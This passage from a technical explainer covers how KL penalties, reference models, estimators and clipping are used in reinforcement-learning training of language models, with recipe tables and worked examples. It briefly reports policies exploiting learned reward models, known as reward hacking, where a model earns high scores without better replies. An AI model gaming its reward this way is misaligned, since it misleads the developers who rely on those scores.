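*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) kept the penalty but weakened it where the pretrained model was uncertain. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat the number as if it had fewer digits. An error at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer. The pretrained model was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

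Their method multiplies the penalty at each token by a power of the pretrained model's certainty, which is 1 when the model is sure of the next token and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. With an exponent of 10, for example, a certainty of 0.87 reduces the penalty to about a quarter of its original size. This strengthens the ordinary KL penalty's tendency to penalize changes less where the reference model is uncertain.

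The modified penalty clearly outperformed the standard one, under which the model often went back to its old predictions at critical tokens. But the main comparison did not include a run with no penalty, so we can't tell from it whether reweighting the penalty works better than removing it. Vassoyan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't help when the pretrained model is confidently wrong, and that their model and task are much simpler than the ones developers care about.

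The direction of the KL penalty also matters. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which tests Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, the reverse KL worked better than the forward KL. The suggested reason is that the forward KL preserves more randomness than is useful for mathematics. The method uses the sign of each sample's log-ratio to decide which tokens deserve credit, and the uncorrected log-ratio worked better than a popular estimator that corrects it so that it is never negative.

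Developers can also reset the reference model during training, as TR-DPO does by periodically replacing it with the current policy. Lee and colleagues compared TR-DPO with their own method, which adjusts β for each preference pair. Using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an automatic judge, they found that adjusting β gave a better trade-off between performance and divergence. They suggest that resetting on a fixed schedule lets the policy move without improving. Their experiment used stored conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't show how resets affect long reasoning runs with fresh samples.

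## What published training recipes do with the reference model

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps while training its reasoning models R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it used about 26 reference models, starting with the pretrained model.

Other developers keep a single reference model or use none. The table compares R1 with the models in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025). InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat model (2023) represent older practice. *Olmo 3* cites DAPO, a public recipe for training reasoning models, and GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, as precedents for removing the KL penalty.

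| System | Training stage | Reference model | β | Place of the penalty | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | PPO with a learned reward | Model fine-tuned on example replies | 0.02 | Reward | Fixed |
| Llama 2, 2023 | PPO with learned rewards | Model before PPO | 0.01 or 0.005, depending on size | Reward | Fixed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | GRPO with checkable answers | Pretrained model, then recent policies | 0.001 | Loss | Reset every 400 steps |
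| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | GRPO, with learned rewards near the end | Fine-tuned model, then recent policies | 0.001 | Loss | Reset every 400 steps |
| DAPO and GLM-4.5, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | None | 0 | None | Absent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | GRPO with checkable answers and rubrics | Not specified | Varies by subject, sometimes 0 | Loss, with a correction | Not specified |
| Olmo 3 Think, 2025 | DPO, then a variant of GRPO | Fine-tuned model for DPO, none for GRPO | 0 in GRPO | Loss in DPO | Fixed, then absent |
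| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Distillation from specialist models | More than ten specialists | Does not apply | The divergence is the loss | Fixed |

The values of β are hard to compare because the recipes scale rewards differently. R1's version of GRPO divides the gap between each reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If a model solves a problem half the time, rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so β = 0.001 acts as 0.0005 would without the division. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, β acts like 0.0001. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original reward, on problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3 omit the division.

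Even without this effect, β = 0.001 is tiny. A reward of 1 for a correct answer offsets a divergence of 1,000 nats, or 0.1 nats for every token of a 10,000-token reply. The exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it is almost always correct unless the reference model has practically no chance of solving the problem. In practice, learning is limited by whether the policy ever samples a correct answer, not by this exact solution.

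### Reasons for dropping the penalty

When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to keep accurate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports that people who drop the KL penalty also argue that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. A model may have to develop behaviors, such as checking its work, that its reference model rarely produced.

DeepSeek-V3.2 reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths of the KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. It presents this as practical experience and gives no figures. The Olmo team calls removing the penalty common practice and writes that doing so "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training".

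Olmo 3's scores don't clearly show whether over-optimization occurred. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps for a later release, Olmo 3.1.

| Test | After DPO | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
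| PopQA (recalling facts) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, with an AI judge) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model improved most clearly on tasks where a program could check the result, and got worse at recalling facts and at chat. A KL penalty is meant to protect such abilities, but the scores don't establish whether it would have helped, because there was no matching run that kept the penalty.

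The Olmo team also removed the penalty for prompts whose answers no program could check. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, graded the replies to these. The team says it focused on mathematics when testing changes to the algorithm, and that the expense of the experiments kept it from testing every choice. Its experience is therefore better evidence for dropping the penalty in mathematics than in chat.

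*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical reason to keep the penalty even when the checker is perfect. Many policies always answer correctly, and a small penalty selects the one closest to the reference model.

### Limiting a learned reward

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It still needed learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with a preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without giving better replies.

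That stage kept most of the first stage's settings, so the team was probably relying on the short duration more than on a penalty with β = 0.001. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty has much the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. InstructGPT and Llama 2 used β values 5 to 20 times as large, though on different reward scales.

DeepSeek later changed the reward model itself. For tasks that are hard to check, V4 uses the policy to judge replies against a rubric, in place of a separate network that returns a single number. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging along with its writing. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust. But the reward changes with the policy, so training has no fixed tilted distribution to approach. The experiments on overoptimization used frozen reward models, so they don't show whether a judge that learns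 alongside the policy is harder to exploit.

Olmo 3's DPO stage keeps a reference model but departs from the theory in another way, because it labels replies by which model wrote them rather than by anyone's preferences. For each prompt, the team took the preferred reply from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Training Olmo to imitate the stronger model's replies had made it worse, but training it to prefer them to the weaker model's replies improved it.

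The preferred reply always comes from one model and the rejected reply from another, so a policy that learns to tell the two models apart can keep lowering the loss by making the first model's replies more likely relative to the second's. Azar and colleagues showed that β does little to keep the policy close to the reference model when one reply is always preferred. This may be why the Olmo team found it important to stop preference training early.

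These reports are limited evidence. Closed laboratories publish few such settings, so the recent rows of the table all describe models with open weights or public recipes. A recipe also changes many things at once. The Olmo team lists seven changes to GRPO, and we can't tell from the final model's success which of them mattered.

### What the code computes

At each position in a reply, the KL divergence is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Most programs estimate it from the one token that the model sampled. Let w = q/p, the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The three common estimators, which John Schulman described in an online note, are

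K1 = −log w,

K2 = ½ (log w)²,

K3 = w − 1 − log w.

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence. It has the right average but is noisy, and it is negative for many tokens. K3 has the same average, because w averages to 1 over tokens drawn from p. It is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. K2's average is wrong, but the error is small when the two distributions are close.

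Suppose the reference model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the policy gives each 0.5. The policy's only parameter is the logit of B. The true divergence is 0.223 nats, and its gradient with respect to that logit is 0.347.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.347 |
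| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.347 | 0.077 |
| K3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | 0.300 | 0.047 |

The gradients differ because changing the policy affects the average in two ways, by changing the estimate for each token and by changing how often each token comes up. When the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the estimates, whereas when it is in the reward, the policy-gradient formula captures only the change in frequencies. For K1 and K3, the two columns add up to the true gradient of 0.347.

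Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the gradient each estimator gives when used in the loss. K1's gradient averages zero, so it adds only noise. K2 gives the correct gradient, even though its estimate of the divergence is biased. K3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(q, p), so it still pulls the policy towards the reference model but leads to a different optimum. They found this error in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in popular open-source software.

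Because it changes the optimum, the programming error can make the penalty less of an obstacle to learning hard problems. In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If we treat the reply as a single action, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 solves that problem 13% of the time with the intended penalty and 80% of the time with the reversed one.

Putting K3 in the reward is worse because it can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives B a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it only 0.01. When the policy samples B, K3 is 45, compared with 0.19 for A. This large penalty for choosing B makes B even rarer.

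### Tests of the estimators

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. K1 in the reward, as in InstructGPT, and K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, were stable.

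Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions, relative to K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to its correct gradient. But the two versions have different target policies, and the same β may not regularize both equally strongly, so a better-chosen β might narrow the gap. Lower values of β worked better in both versions.

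DeepSeek had corrected the error by V3.2. R1's published formula puts plain K3 in the loss, while V3.2 multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. This ratio starts at 1, so it doesn't change the initial value of the penalty, but differentiating it adds the missing part of the gradient.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that plain K3 reacts too strongly to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. If the policy gives a token probability p = 0.001 and the reference model gives it q = 0.5, then w = q/p = 500, and plain K3 multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by 1 − w, or −499. With the correction, the terms in w cancel and the multiplier is log(p/q), or −6.2. The DeepSeek team says the large updates from plain K3 degraded samples and made training unstable.

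*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes another fix, which reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. It also warns that K2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy, though usually less biased than the alternatives. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the estimators on diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Training stayed smooth with K2 in the loss, but with K1 it broke down as the estimated divergence fell far below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

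Correcting each token separately still leaves out part of the gradient for a whole reply. In the earlier two-token example, the best policy diverges from the reference model by a further 0.47 nats after a first B, but not at all after a first A. Choosing B first therefore leads to a later penalty, which a token-by-token loss leaves out when adjusting the first token. Tang and Munos recover the full gradient by penalizing each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. A penalty in the reward also gives the full gradient if the algorithm credits each token with all the rewards that follow it.

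### Clipping without a reference model

Most recipes that drop the reference penalty keep PPO's clipping, which compares the policy with the version that generated the latest samples. If a sampled token led to a good result, clipping removes the incentive to raise its probability further once it has risen by a set fraction, often 20%. For a token that starts at 0.10, this happens at 0.12, but the next batch then starts from 0.12. At 20% per batch, a token with a probability of 0.001 could become nearly certain after 38 batches, while a penalty for moving away from a fixed model would keep growing.

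Clipping can also limit KL, but the limit applies to each step. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that limiting K3 is equivalent to clipping the probability ratio x, the new probability divided by the old one, to a certain range. Keeping x − 1 − log x below 0.033, for example, keeps x between about 0.76 and 1.28, which allows larger increases than decreases. DAPO and Olmo 3 also set a higher limit for increases, to permit larger updates.

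R1 was trained with a clipping setting of 10, much looser than the common 0.2. A token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping took effect, and clipping didn't limit how far it could fall. The DeepSeek team found that lower settings cut off the learning signal from many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests clipping in runs with no reference penalty. Removing the correction for older samples made almost no difference as long as clipping remained, but a basic policy-gradient method without clipping collapsed. A recipe that drops the reference model may therefore still need to limit each update.

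A strong enough reference penalty can sometimes stabilize training without clipping or a probability ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Without either, training collapsed within about 180 steps in both runs, but adding a sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilized it.

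Another Countdown run used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, but its reward still fell to zero at around step 900. The run made only one update per batch, so the policy still matched the one that had produced the samples and clipping had no effect. The models and tasks differ too much for this result to explain R1's stability, but it shows that a nonzero β does not always prevent collapse.

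Shah and colleagues found that the KL penalty was useful when older versions of the policy generated the samples, as often happens in large training runs. On Countdown, training was unstable without the penalty, but using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept it stable at β = 0.005. The Olmo team's statement that removing the penalty doesn't destabilize training is therefore not true in general, though it may be true of the team's own setup, which had several other safeguards.

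### From penalty to objective

For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models. It then replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. A single student model writes its own replies and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. Its loss is

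Σ wᵢ KL(p, Eᵢ),

where Eᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight. For a mathematics problem, the aim is for the student to follow mainly the mathematics specialist. If two specialists have equal weight and give a reply probabilities of 90% and 50%, the best compromise is 75%, because the optimum averages the logarithms of the odds.

This loss has no reward term, but the original theory still applies. The penalized objective equals β log Z − β KL(p, t), so if a specialist has reached its tilted distribution t, a student that minimizes its divergence from the specialist also maximizes the specialist's penalized reward. In practice, specialists only approximate t, and the student also learns their errors.

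DeepSeek computed these divergences over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. Storing every specialist's probabilities would have taken too much space, so the team saved each specialist's final internal state at each position and recalculated the probabilities when needed. It kept at most one specialist's output layer in a processor's memory at a time. A developer that can do this for more than ten specialists could also keep one reference model, so memory alone would not force it to drop the KL penalty.
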